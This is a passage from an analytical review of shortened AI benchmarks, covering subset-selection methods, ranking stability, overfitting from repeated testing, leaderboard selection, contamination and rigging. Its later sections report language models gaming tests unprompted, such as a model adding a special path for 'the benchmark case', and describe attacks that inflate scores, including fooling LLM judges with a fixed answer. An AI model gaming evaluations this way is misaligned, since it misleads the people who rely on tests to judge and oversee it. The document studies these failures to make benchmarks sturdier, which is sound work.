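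| Physics | 118 | 18 | 15% | 10 points |
| Health | 56 | 27 | 48% | 8 points |
| Biology | 59 | 33 | 56% | 8 points |

The more even mix helps a tester who wants some information about every subject, but it changes what the average measures. When a method moves 6% of the questions from mathematics to biology, a model that is 30 points better at mathematics than at biology loses 1.8 points without any change in ability. With the settings that Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend, the average error on MMLU-Pro was 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random subsets of the same size. The ranking was less affected, with a rank correlation of 0.985, compared with 0.992 for random subsets.

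The method removes only duplicates if questions with similar text produce similar results. Kjorvezir and colleagues tested this by pairing each discarded MMLU-Pro question with the closest one they had kept. On average, 64.2% of the 66 models had the same outcome on both questions in a pair, compared with 64.0% for pairs matched only by subject and difficulty. The closest remaining question was therefore no better a substitute than any other question of the same subject and difficulty. Vivek and colleagues had seen something similar in a map of MMLU results. Of the six subjects they examined, high school and college physics shared the most vocabulary, but models' success on one often didn't go along with success on the other.

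A tester who removes questions because their wording is similar can therefore lose information about models while appearing to remove only repetition. Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that heavy pruning may remove tests of rare capabilities, which matters most in safety testing, where the aim can be to find a single rare failure.

### Choosing items for coverage or for disagreement

EffiEval tries to protect coverage by choosing questions that activate different neurons (internal units) in a model. Wang and colleagues ran one model, usually Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on every question and recorded which neurons contributed most to each answer. They then built the subset one question at a time, always adding the question that activated the most neurons not yet covered. The method stops when the subset covers a chosen share of the neurons that the full benchmark activates.

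This method needs no record of past scores, so it doesn't assume that old models' strengths and weaknesses will recur. At a neuron coverage of 80%, it kept 125 of the 10,000 questions in HellaSwag and 2,082 of the 14,000 in MMLU, which makes MMLU much more varied by this measure. The MMLU subset included all 57 subjects. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage over the two small subsets, but the full coverage comes mainly from using twenty times as many questions. A random draw of 2,082 questions would almost certainly include every subject too, since even a subject with only 100 questions would contribute about 15.

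The results also depended on which model supplied the neurons. With Llama, the 2,082 questions gave an average error of 0.94 points over 17 models, the same as random sampling, and a slightly better ranking than random sampling did. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error was 10.85 points and the ranking was worse than with random sampling. Wang and colleagues report that some of the questions chosen with Qwen were so easy that they couldn't separate models. Covering many neurons in one model evidently doesn't guarantee a balanced test for other models.

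Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *DISCO* and argue that variety among the questions isn't essential. DISCO keeps the questions on which existing models disagree most. It scores each question by taking the highest probability that any existing model gives each answer option, then averaging these maximums. With four options, the score is 0.25 if all models give the same probabilities, and 1 if every option has some model that is certain of it. DISCO then runs the new model on the highest-scoring questions and predicts its full benchmark score by comparing its answer probabilities with those of the existing models.

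On MMLU, 100 selected questions gave an average error of 1.07 points and a rank correlation of 0.987 for models newer than the source models. Plain random sampling gave 3.45 points and 0.916. Most of the 2.38-point reduction in error came from predicting scores by comparing answer patterns, which lowered the error by 1.64 points, to 1.81, even with randomly chosen questions. Choosing the questions accounted for the rest, less than a third of the reduction.

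The method depends heavily on past data. Its rank correlation was 0.987 with 382 source models, 0.844 with 30 and 0.787 with 10. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the weaker half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets, the correlation fell to 0.892, barely above the 0.874 of random sampling. They consider such a large gap between sources and targets unrealistic, because developers' early versions are often weaker than the best existing models. That reason applies to models in development but doesn't cover a record-breaking release.

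DISCO leaves out skills that all current models share. If every source model confidently gives the right answer to simple unit conversions, those questions score near the bottom and the method drops them. If further training later damages a model's ability to convert units, no question in the subset would reveal it, and the prediction would rest on the model's resemblance to older models that could do the conversions. DISCO does tend to keep hard questions on which models choose different wrong answers, because it measures how much their answers differ rather than how much they differ in correctness.

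Forcing DISCO to take equal numbers of questions from each MMLU subject lowered the rank correlation from 0.987 to 0.978. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that balancing by subject isn't effective. They are right about ranking, but a tester who cares about coverage might accept such a small loss. Still, with or without balancing, 100 questions over 57 subjects leave an average of fewer than two questions per subject.

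Both papers judge their subsets by the overall score and ranking, so their headline results don't show how well either method preserves scores on particular skills. EffiEval's large MMLU subset has an average of 37 questions per subject, so a subject score near 75% would have a standard error of about 7 points. That could reveal a drop from 75% to 25%, but a drop to 65% would be hard to see. DISCO's 100 questions are too few to measure subject scores directly, so they would have to be predicted. One could train its predictor on earlier models' subject scores, but it would then infer a new model's legal knowledge mostly from answers about other subjects, and would fail if the relationship between those subjects and law were different in the new model.

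A researcher could check this with existing response matrices by estimating held-out models' scores in each subject and comparing those estimates with the full results. The most useful figure would be the error in the worst subject, since an average over 57 subjects can hide a large error in one.

### Variety makes rankings less stable

Keeping a test as varied as possible has its own drawback, though it is the natural response to lost coverage. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a suite to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some suites average the scores from each task. Others, such as HELM, use only each task's ranking and order models by how often they beat the others. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a classic result about elections, shows that no rule for combining rankings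 can satisfy every condition on a short, reasonable list. Zhang and Hardt examine how serious this problem is in practice and whether it extends to averaged scores.

They measure diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. For *n* tasks and *m* models,

> diversity = 1 − 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

Each model's ranks over all tasks add up to a total, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With two tasks and three models, identical rankings give totals of 2, 4 and 6. The average is 4, so *S* = 8 and diversity is 1 − 96/96 = 0. If the second task swaps the top two models, the totals are 3, 3 and 6, so *S* = 6 and diversity is 0.25. If it reverses the whole order, every total is 4 and diversity is 1.

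Sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that irrelevant changes can cause. For suites that average scores, a change is irrelevant if it preserves the order of the models within each task. One example is replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers, which pulls every model's score toward the guessing rate. The table shows the effect on two models of randomizing half the answer key for task 1, which has four options per question.

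| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Task 1 with noise | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Model B | 70% | 76% | 73% | 47.5% | 61.8% |

Model A is still better at task 1 and model B at task 2, but B now leads overall because the noise halved A's advantage on task 1 and left B's advantage on task 2 unchanged. If A had been better at both tasks, no amount of noise could have reversed the order, so a reversal can happen only when each model is better at a different task.

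For suites that combine rankings, the irrelevant change is adding other models. In one example from the paper, three models are ranked on nine tasks, and the first two tie with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. A fourth model is then added that loses to the second on all nine tasks but beats the first on three. The second model now has 19 wins out of 27 and the first has 16, so the second ranks higher although neither model changed.

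Zhang and Hardt estimated diversity and sensitivity for seven suites that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, covering language, code and images. In both groups, more diverse suites were more sensitive. A suite that repeats a single task is perfectly stable but has no diversity, while a suite with random rankings has the most diversity but a meaningless overall order. None of the existing suites had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between these two extremes.

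Sensitivity measures the worst change that Zhang and Hardt's search could find, so ordinary changes will usually affect the ranking less. But dropping a benchmark gives it a weight of zero, which is a stronger change than adding noise to its answers and can easily alter the ranking in a diverse suite.

Sha and Zhao gave the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard random weights 10,000 times, and the top model changed in 38% of the trials. With weights close to equal, it changed in 12%. The suite has an ED of only 1.7, but low diversity stabilizes the broad ranking more than it stabilizes first place, because the leading models are close together and small differences between benchmarks decide their order.

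They also proved a limit on how well any average can represent two benchmarks that disagree. If the correlation between two sets of scores is *ρ*, the best that a weighted average can do for both at once is a correlation of

> √((1 + *ρ*)/2)

with each of them, which it reaches at equal weights once both are on the same scale. For MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, with *ρ* = 0.96, the limit is 0.99, so the average loses almost nothing. For unrelated benchmarks it is 0.71. For MATH and MuSR among the 188 well-known models, with *ρ* = −0.64, it is only 0.42, so a combined ranking of these models would be a poor guide to either skill.

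Shortening a suite can therefore create a conflict between removing overlap and preserving the original ranking. Sha and Zhao kept three of the six leaderboard benchmarks, IFEval, MATH and MuSR, because they overlap little. Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.837, and only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. Of all the possible sets of four benchmarks, the one that best preserved the ranking, with a tau of 0.943, contained both of the near-duplicates, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. The original average counts what these two share twice, so a subset has to do the same to copy the ranking. Choosing a subset by its agreement with the full suite can therefore favor one that keeps this repetition over one that measures something new instead.

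The trade-off applies only to the combined ranking. Benchmarks in a suite can disagree strongly and still each give stable results, as long as each has enough items to support its own score. The model that led the six-benchmark average ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH, so a buyer who needs a model for mathematics would learn more from the MATH scores alone than from any weighting of all six.

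## Is a smaller test easier to overfit through repeated attempts?

When developers use a subset to choose between versions of a system, they keep the versions that score well. Some of those versions score well only because they happen to suit the items in the subset. This can happen with any test, but it causes a larger error on a small one.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a system on the same 100 items. Each version has a true accuracy of 50%, and the versions' errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version scores about 59%, which is 9 points above its true accuracy. On 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.5 points, and the best version's score is only about 0.9 points too high.

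The table gives the average inflation, in points, for other numbers of versions.

| Versions tried | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Trying 100 versions instead of 20 raises the inflation by about a third, while cutting the test to a hundredth of its size multiplies the inflation by ten.

Subsets with unequal weights are easier to overfit than their size suggests. In Yauney and colleagues' large Anchor Points subset, a tenth of the items carried half the weight. If the same were true of a 100-item subset, the standard error would be 8.3 points, the same as for 36 equally weighted items, and the best of 20 versions would score about 16 points too high.

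Picking the best of several versions inflates the score less when the versions are similar. An easy subset raises all 20 scores together, so it doesn't help any one version win. Only luck that the versions don't share matters, so a correlation of *ρ* between their results multiplies the inflation by √(1 − *ρ*). In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the inflation in the 100-item example from 9.3 points to 5.9. Versions that differ only in a line of instructions may be even more alike, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the inflation to 3 points.

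If the versions really differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score makes sense, but a small test exaggerates the winner's score more and tends to pick a worse version. Suppose the true scores of the 20 versions have a standard deviation of 2 points. On 100 items, the winner scores about 10 points above the average version, but only 1.4 of those points reflect better quality. On 10,000 items, the winner scores 3.8 points above the average, and 3.6 of those points reflect better quality.

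A team can remove the exaggeration by testing the winning version on fresh items. If the smaller test is a subset of a large benchmark, the team can use the items left out of it, as long as nobody has used them to choose between versions.

### Learning from earlier results

The team in this example fixed its 20 versions before testing any of them. Developers usually look at one result before deciding what to try next, which can cause more overfitting. Mania and colleagues explain that for *k* systems fixed in advance, the error on *n* items is at most on the order of √(log(*k*)/*n*). If each system can depend on earlier results, the error can reach the order of √(*k*/*n*). Going from 20 attempts to 2,000 raises the first expression by about 60% and the second tenfold.

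Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives an explicit limit that depends on how much feedback the developer receives, measured in bits. An answer of "better" or "worse" is one bit. After *k* bits of feedback from a test of *N* randomly drawn items, the final system satisfies

> measured score − true score ≤ *B* × √(((*k* + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / (2*N*))

with a probability of at least 1 − *β*. Here *B* is the range of possible scores on an item, or 100 points for items marked right or wrong. At 95% confidence (*β* = 0.05), ten one-bit answers allow an inflation of up to 23 points on 100 items and 2.3 points on 10,000.

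The proof works by counting the systems the developer could end up with. If each attempt depends only on the feedback so far, ten one-bit answers can lead to at most 2,048 different systems, including the original. This set is fixed before anyone draws the test items, so for each system the test is an ordinary random sample. The chance that a particular system scores at least 23 points too high on 100 items is at most about 1 in 41,000. Multiplying by 2,048 shows that the chance of any of them doing so is at most about 5%.

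The table gives the limit, in points, for larger amounts of feedback.

| Feedback | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 23 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 bits | 60 | 19 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 bits | no limit | 59 | 19 |

Exact scores provide more feedback than better-or-worse answers. A score on 100 items has 101 possible values, so it provides 6.7 bits of information, while a score on 10,000 items provides 13.3 bits. Ten exact scores therefore raise the limits to about 50 points on 100 items and 7 points on 10,000.

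These limits cover every possible strategy, including deliberate attacks, so an ordinary team will usually stay far below them. But Gallego describes an attack that comes within a constant factor of the limit using only better-or-worse answers. Suppose a system can recognize 20 kinds of item that are equally common in general. A test of 100 items will, by chance, contain more of some kinds than others. The attacker builds a version that does better on kind 1 and worse on kind 2 by the same amount, then asks whether it beats the original. If it does, kind 1 is more common in the test. After ten comparisons, one for each pair of kinds, the attacker combines the winning choices into one system. Its measured score goes up, but its true average stays the same because every gain on one kind comes with an equal loss on another.

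If the attacker can raise or lower performance on each kind by 50 points, the expected inflation is about 13 points on 100 items and 1.3 points on 10,000. These figures use the constant from Gallego's simulations. Gallego proves a lower minimum, 2.8 points on 100 items and 0.28 on 10,000, which also grows with √(*k*/*N*).

The attack assumes that the system can recognize individual items, or at least kinds of item, and can change its performance on each one separately. This is easy for a program that receives the test's settings as inputs, but harder for a developer who only changes a model's general instructions, because one change affects many items at once.

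Gallego also proves that inflation is small if a system can recognize only a limited number of values and the test draws from a very large range. For example, a program can have a special case for each of the few standard numbers in an encryption method, but not for each of 100,000 possible problem sizes. This protection fails if the program can sort the values into broad groups, such as small and large.

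### Overfitting without an instruction to cheat

Gallego then tested whether language models find such shortcuts on their own. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote graphics processor programs for 10 scientific computing tasks and 12 cryptography tasks. In each of a run's 10 to 15 rounds, a model revised the best program so far, and the test software checked the new version's results and measured its speed in three settings, such as three problem sizes. The new version replaced the old one if it scored higher. After the last round, Gallego ran the best program in a held-out setting that hadn't counted toward the score. Nobody told the models to cheat, and the task descriptions required programs that would work in general.

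In 53 runs, the winning program was at least 5% faster than the original in the tested settings. In 16 of them (30%), it gained less than 5% in the held-out setting or gave wrong results there. Gallego sorted these failures by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program was tuned to the tested settings | 9 | 8.1 times as fast in the tested settings, 10% slower in the held-out one |
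| A part of the program that the test never ran was wrong | 2 | 36.5 times as fast in the tested settings, wrong results in the held-out one |
| The method suited the pattern of the tested data | 3 | 6.9 times as fast on evenly spread data, 2% faster on uneven data |
| The hardware left no room for improvement | 2 | 1.4 times as fast in the tested settings, 1% faster in the held-out one |

In the first example, all the tested settings used degree 2 in a step of a cryptographic proof, while the held-out setting used degree 3. Opus 4.7 added a fast path for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case".

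The last two cases are benign, because the original program was already running close to the hardware's limit in the held-out setting. Without them, the failure rate is 14 in 53, or 26%. The count leaves out four programs that passed only after the task description revealed the held-out setting and the model wrote a special path for it. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the hints, and the special paths that depended on the hints disappeared without them. The number of passes barely changed, from seven out of nine to eight out of nine, but one program's speed in the held-out setting fell from 2.3 times that of the original to 0.7 times.

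This is good evidence that selection by score can produce gaming without any instruction to cheat. It is weak evidence about test size, because every test Gallego tried had only three settings. With three settings, the formula gives no useful limit even for ten one-bit answers. The held-out settings were also often of a different kind from the tested ones, so a program that failed on them might still have passed on a new setting of the original kind.

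The failure rate is also uncertain. Gallego used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and ran each combination of task and model once. When Gallego repeated three runs, one gain didn't recur, and another recurred through a different shortcut, with almost the same loss in the held-out setting. A language model graded the causes of failure, and a second grading matched the first in 15 of 21 cases.

Gallego draws six rules from the results:

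- Check that task descriptions don't reveal the held-out setting.
- Don't take held-out settings from a short public list, since models may already know it.
- Don't rely on written prohibitions. The program with the fast path for degree 2 obeyed a rule against building in fixed settings, because it read the degree first and then chose the path.
- Search the code for special cases, but don't stop there. One program ran at a third of its original speed in the held-out setting although its code contained no new special case.
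- Measure held-out performance as well as correctness. Eight of the nine programs tuned to the tested settings gave correct results but ran slower than the originals.
- Report the cause of each failure along with the failure rate.

### Why heavily reused tests have held up

Machine learning competitions have involved thousands of attempts on the same test items, with prize money as an incentive, and they show much less overfitting than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test during the competition, and a private part decides the final ranking. If entrants overfit to the public part, they should score higher on it than on the private part.

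There was little sign of overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was within 2 points in either direction, and the gaps were roughly symmetric around zero, as chance would produce. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had only 90 public items, and two others had private parts of 100 and 209 items. A fourth had about 4,000 items, but they came from brain recordings of only seven people. In the fifth, the organizers hadn't split the items at random.

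Four of the five exceptions therefore had tests that were small in some sense, but this doesn't prove that small tests caused overfitting. A small private part makes the final score noisier without making the public score easier to inflate. In the two competitions with small private parts, the gap also shrank among the very best entries, where overfitting should have been worst. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 items as a safe minimum, far more than most reduced benchmarks keep.

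The size of the tests explains part of the favorable result. The most popular accuracy competition had 35,247 entries and 249,344 public items. Even if all the entries had been equally good and independent, with accuracies near 50%, the best public score would have been only about 0.4 points too high. But another competition had 24,263 entries and only 3,171 public items, so under the same assumptions its best public score could have been about 3.6 points too high. Its top entries tended to do slightly better on the private part, so something besides test size must have limited the overfitting.

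One likely reason is that the entries are similar to each other. Another is that entrants may use little of the feedback they get. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that someone who only checks whether a new entry clearly beats the previous best learns little about the individual test items. Successful entries may also rely mostly on general choices, such as a better type of model, that work equally well on new data.

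*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) examined whether this holds when language models do the research. Agents using Claude Opus trained machine learning models on eight datasets and could check their scores on a validation set up to several hundred times. Their scores on unseen data stayed close to their validation scores throughout. The agents did just as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far.

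Bertran and colleagues then condensed each improvement into a description of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a new agent that had no access to the validation set. The new agent matched the original agent's validation result, within a 5% margin, in 38 of 41 cases. This suggests that the strategies were simple and general, since such a short description has little room for details about particular items.

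The same agents did overfit when they could read the validation data and were told to maximize the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Some of these tests also used smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, so we can't separate the effect of test size from the effects of access and instructions.

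Each validation set in the main experiment had at least 5,000 examples (or, for the language task, 5 million tokens of text), so the favorable result doesn't show that small subsets are safe. For 50 one-bit answers with at most seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues' formula limits the inflation to 4.7 points on 5,000 items and 33 points on 100 items. They also describe a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, which found that overfitting while tuning a model's settings is common but usually mild. In some cases, the tuned settings did worse on new data than simple defaults.

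In these experiments, language models were the researchers. There is less evidence about language models as the systems being tested. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), agents chose training data for other models on four tasks. Scores improved steadily on the benchmarks the agents used for feedback, but gains on held-out benchmarks varied. The paper warns that repeated optimization can overfit the feedback.

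The fixed subset that She and Lin deployed at Meta is a practical example of a small test that is used repeatedly. It also worked for five other families of agents without adjustment, but its accuracy figures come from past runs of the full benchmark, so they don't measure overfitting from repeated use. If Meta's engineers made 30 better-or-worse decisions with a random 200-question subset, scores could be inflated by up to 25 points under Gallego's formula, at 95% confidence. With all 519 questions, the limit would be 15 points, so the full benchmark could also be overfit.

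### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Selection can also distort a leaderboard if developers test many versions and publish only the best. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers could test several variants without having to publish all the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

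Singh and colleagues measured the effect by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulated the gain from private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

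The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in their simulation. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena added that the paper's simulation does not separate finding a variant that really is better, which a benchmark should help with, from picking one that was lucky. LMArena also said that all developers could test private variants if it had the capacity, and that the two identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error.

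LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary noise, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. The margins of error were about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's figure is lower because it assumes more votes, and so less noise. On present evidence, the gain from luck alone is probably closer to 10 or 20 points than to 100, but even a gain that small can move a model past several close competitors.

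LMArena's strongest argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release and gradually remove the inflation. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A fixed subset has no such correction, because rerunning the winner on the same 100 items mostly reproduces its lucky score. Even fresh votes don't show how many attempts a developer made. The software developer Simon Willison criticized LMArena's first public reply for ignoring this point, since readers who can't see the hidden scores know less about how reliably a company builds good models.

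### Reporting only clear improvements

A leaderboard can limit overfitting by hiding small score differences, which developers could otherwise use to learn about the test items. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, publishes a new score only if it beats the best so far by more than a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the old score. With a margin of 2 points and a best score of 70%, the leaderboard shows 70% for an entry that scores 71.3% and 74% for one that scores 74.1%.

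Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of

> (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

for *k* entries and *n* test items, however the developers choose their entries. With exact scores, the error can grow with √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder therefore makes the number of attempts much less important, but the size of the test still matters. Ignoring the logarithm, a test 100 times larger has an error limit about 4.6 times smaller.

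In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the exponent from 1/3 to 2/5 by adding random noise to the comparisons and the published scores. With this version, making the test 100 times larger makes the limit about 6.3 times smaller, compared with 10 times smaller for systems fixed in advance.

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder against an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test with yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. If the leaderboard reports exact scores, after 100 submissions the vote scores about 71% on a 100-item test, but only about 52% on a 10,000-item test. In a simulation with 4,000 items, a standard leaderboard greatly overrated the attacker, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range of chance. Hardt found another attack that biases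 the Ladder substantially but has little effect on the noisy version. An entrant can also collect more feedback by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The Ladder does little harm to honest entrants when the test is large. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real entries in a Kaggle competition with 3,600 public items, the ranking barely changed.

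On a small test, however, the Ladder would hide many real improvements. In the version that Blum and Hardt recommend for practical use, a new entry must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If the two give different answers on 20% of the items, that margin is about 4.5 points on 100 items and 0.45 points on 10,000. A real improvement of 2 points would go undetected about 70% of the time on the smaller test, but almost never on the larger one.

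## Is a smaller test easier to cheat on deliberately, and what protects it?

A developer who wants a better score without a better model can train on the test's own questions, target the few answers that count most in the estimate, or trick the software that marks the answers. Shrinking a test makes its answers easier to learn if the cheater knows which questions remain, but it makes little difference to someone who can trick the marking software.

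### Learning the answers

On a test of *n* equally weighted items, each memorized answer that replaces a wrong one adds 100/*n* points. Ten such answers add 10 points on a 100-item subset but only 0.07 points on the full MMLU, which has 14,000 items. Gaining 10 points on the full test takes 1,400 such answers.

Memorizing an answer adds nothing if the model would have gotten that item right anyway. A model that scores 75% and memorizes ten random answers from a 100-item subset gains an average of 2.5 points on the subset. If it memorizes all 100, it gets a perfect score on the subset, but its full MMLU score rises by less than 0.2 points.

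Models also don't always use what they have memorized. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz in which models could store test items without answering them any better. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on three copies of every item from six mathematics and science tests, mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 ordinary examples, so it still failed nearly half of the questions it had trained on.

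With enough repetition, even tiny models can learn whole benchmarks. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained models with fewer than 250 million parameters on the public test items of HELM-lite, a reduced suite with 10 of HELM's 42 scenarios. After training on nine scenarios, a model with 139 million parameters beat the best score on the May 2025 leaderboard in all nine, but it scored zero on the tenth, OpenBookQA.

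Hasan and colleagues didn't test the full suite, so their results don't show whether it is harder to cheat on. A model that scored 90% on ten memorized scenarios and 3% on the other 32 would average about 24% over all 42, so running the full suite would expose cheating limited to those ten. But if the other scenarios are public too, a cheater can train on all of them, so a large test mainly protects against people who have only some of its items.

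Test items also turn up in the training data of widely available models, a problem known as contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for it in four base models, which have gone through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a different test item as leaked if the model reproduced it word for word with the correct answer.

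Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited about 158 of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval (96%) and about 970 MMLU questions (6.9%). Memorization could therefore account for nearly all of its HumanEval score but at most 7 points of its MMLU score, even though the model had memorized about six times as many MMLU questions.

When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and ERNIE dropped from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction wrongly penalizes models for leaked items they could have solved without help, and it misses items they had learned but didn't recite. It also can't show whether anyone cheated on purpose, because public test items can enter training data by accident. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), even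 one copy of the MATH test set in the training data lowered a model's prediction error on that set below the estimated minimum for training on clean data.

Agent benchmarks are especially exposed because they have few tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. On nine of them, the model appeared to state rules that the hidden tests check but the instructions never mention, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so some may be wrong. If recalled rules turned nine failures into passes, the score on the full test would rise by nearly 14 percentage points.

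### Targeting the answers that count most

Many reduced benchmarks give their items unequal weights. If an item stands for a cluster with 3% of the benchmark's questions, a correct answer to it adds 3 points to the estimated score. Anyone who can compute that estimate can also find the items with the largest weights and learn those first.

The table shows the most that ten learned answers could add. Its last row assumes weights as uneven as those in Yauney and colleagues' large Anchor Points subset.

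| Test | Largest gain from ten answers |
|---|---|
| Full MMLU, 14,000 items | 0.07 points |
| 1,000 items with equal weights | 1 point |
| 100 items with equal weights | 10 points |
| 100 items, with half the weight on ten of them | 50 points |

Some answers also count more than others in estimates based on item response theory (IRT), even though these estimates have no explicit cluster weights. In the two-parameter version, a right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Suppose a subset has 100 items, all matched in difficulty to the model's ability. One has a discrimination of 3 and the rest have a discrimination of 1, so the total information is 0.25 × (99 + 9) = 27. Changing the answer to the unusual item from wrong to right raises the estimated ability by about 3/27, or 0.11 units. Near this level, each unit of ability raises the predicted chance of solving a typical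 item by about 25 percentage points, so the estimated full score rises by 2.8 points, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary item.

On a fixed test scored this way, a hard item counts for no more than an easy one with the same discrimination. A cheater would therefore gain most from targeting the items that best separate models, which many selection methods also tend to keep.

A suite's scoring rule creates a similar opening. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a model in first place. If the suite averages its scores, the answer is the smallest *k* for which

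> sum of the *k* largest possible gains ≥ number of tasks × gap to the leader

Suppose a model is 5 points behind the leader on average and can gain 40 points on any task by training on its test items. With 57 tasks, it has to make up 57 × 5 = 285 points in total, which takes eight tasks. With ten tasks, it has to make up 50 points, which takes two. The developer has to train the model on a similar share of the suite in both cases, but the smaller suite requires only a quarter as many tasks.

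Gordienko and colleagues applied this to 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, assuming that training on a task raises a model's score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else. The table gives the number of tasks the median model would need.

| Scoring rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of head-to-head comparisons | 29 | 12 |
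| Average share of models beaten on each task | 44.5 | 22 |

The two suites differ in their models and tasks as well as their size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. The effect of the scoring rule is clearer. With an average score, a huge gain on one task can offset small deficits on many others. Ranking by the share of models beaten makes cheating take more work, because a model can't do better than first place on any task. However, Zhang and Hardt showed that adding or removing other models can change the order under this rule.

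Models that are already strong can reach first place by training on fewer tasks. On MMLU, 14% of the 22 models could do so by training on at most five subjects if the suite averaged its scores. This estimate is very uncertain because there are so few models (95% interval 0 to 32%).

A tester can limit how much any one source contributes. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which scores automatic code reviewers by how developers respond to their suggestions, counts at most 50 proposed code changes from any one combination of author, project and reviewer. A reduced benchmark could cap its item weights in the same way, but large clusters would then count for less than their share of the full benchmark. Keeping several items from each large cluster would be better because it preserves the cluster's full weight. If a cluster makes up 3% of the benchmark, for example, three items from it would each carry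 1% of the total weight.

### Tricking the grader

Some benchmarks use a language model to judge written answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions), a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto (500 questions), and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench (80 questions). The answer exploited the judge rather than any particular question, so adding more questions of the same kind would not have prevented the cheating.

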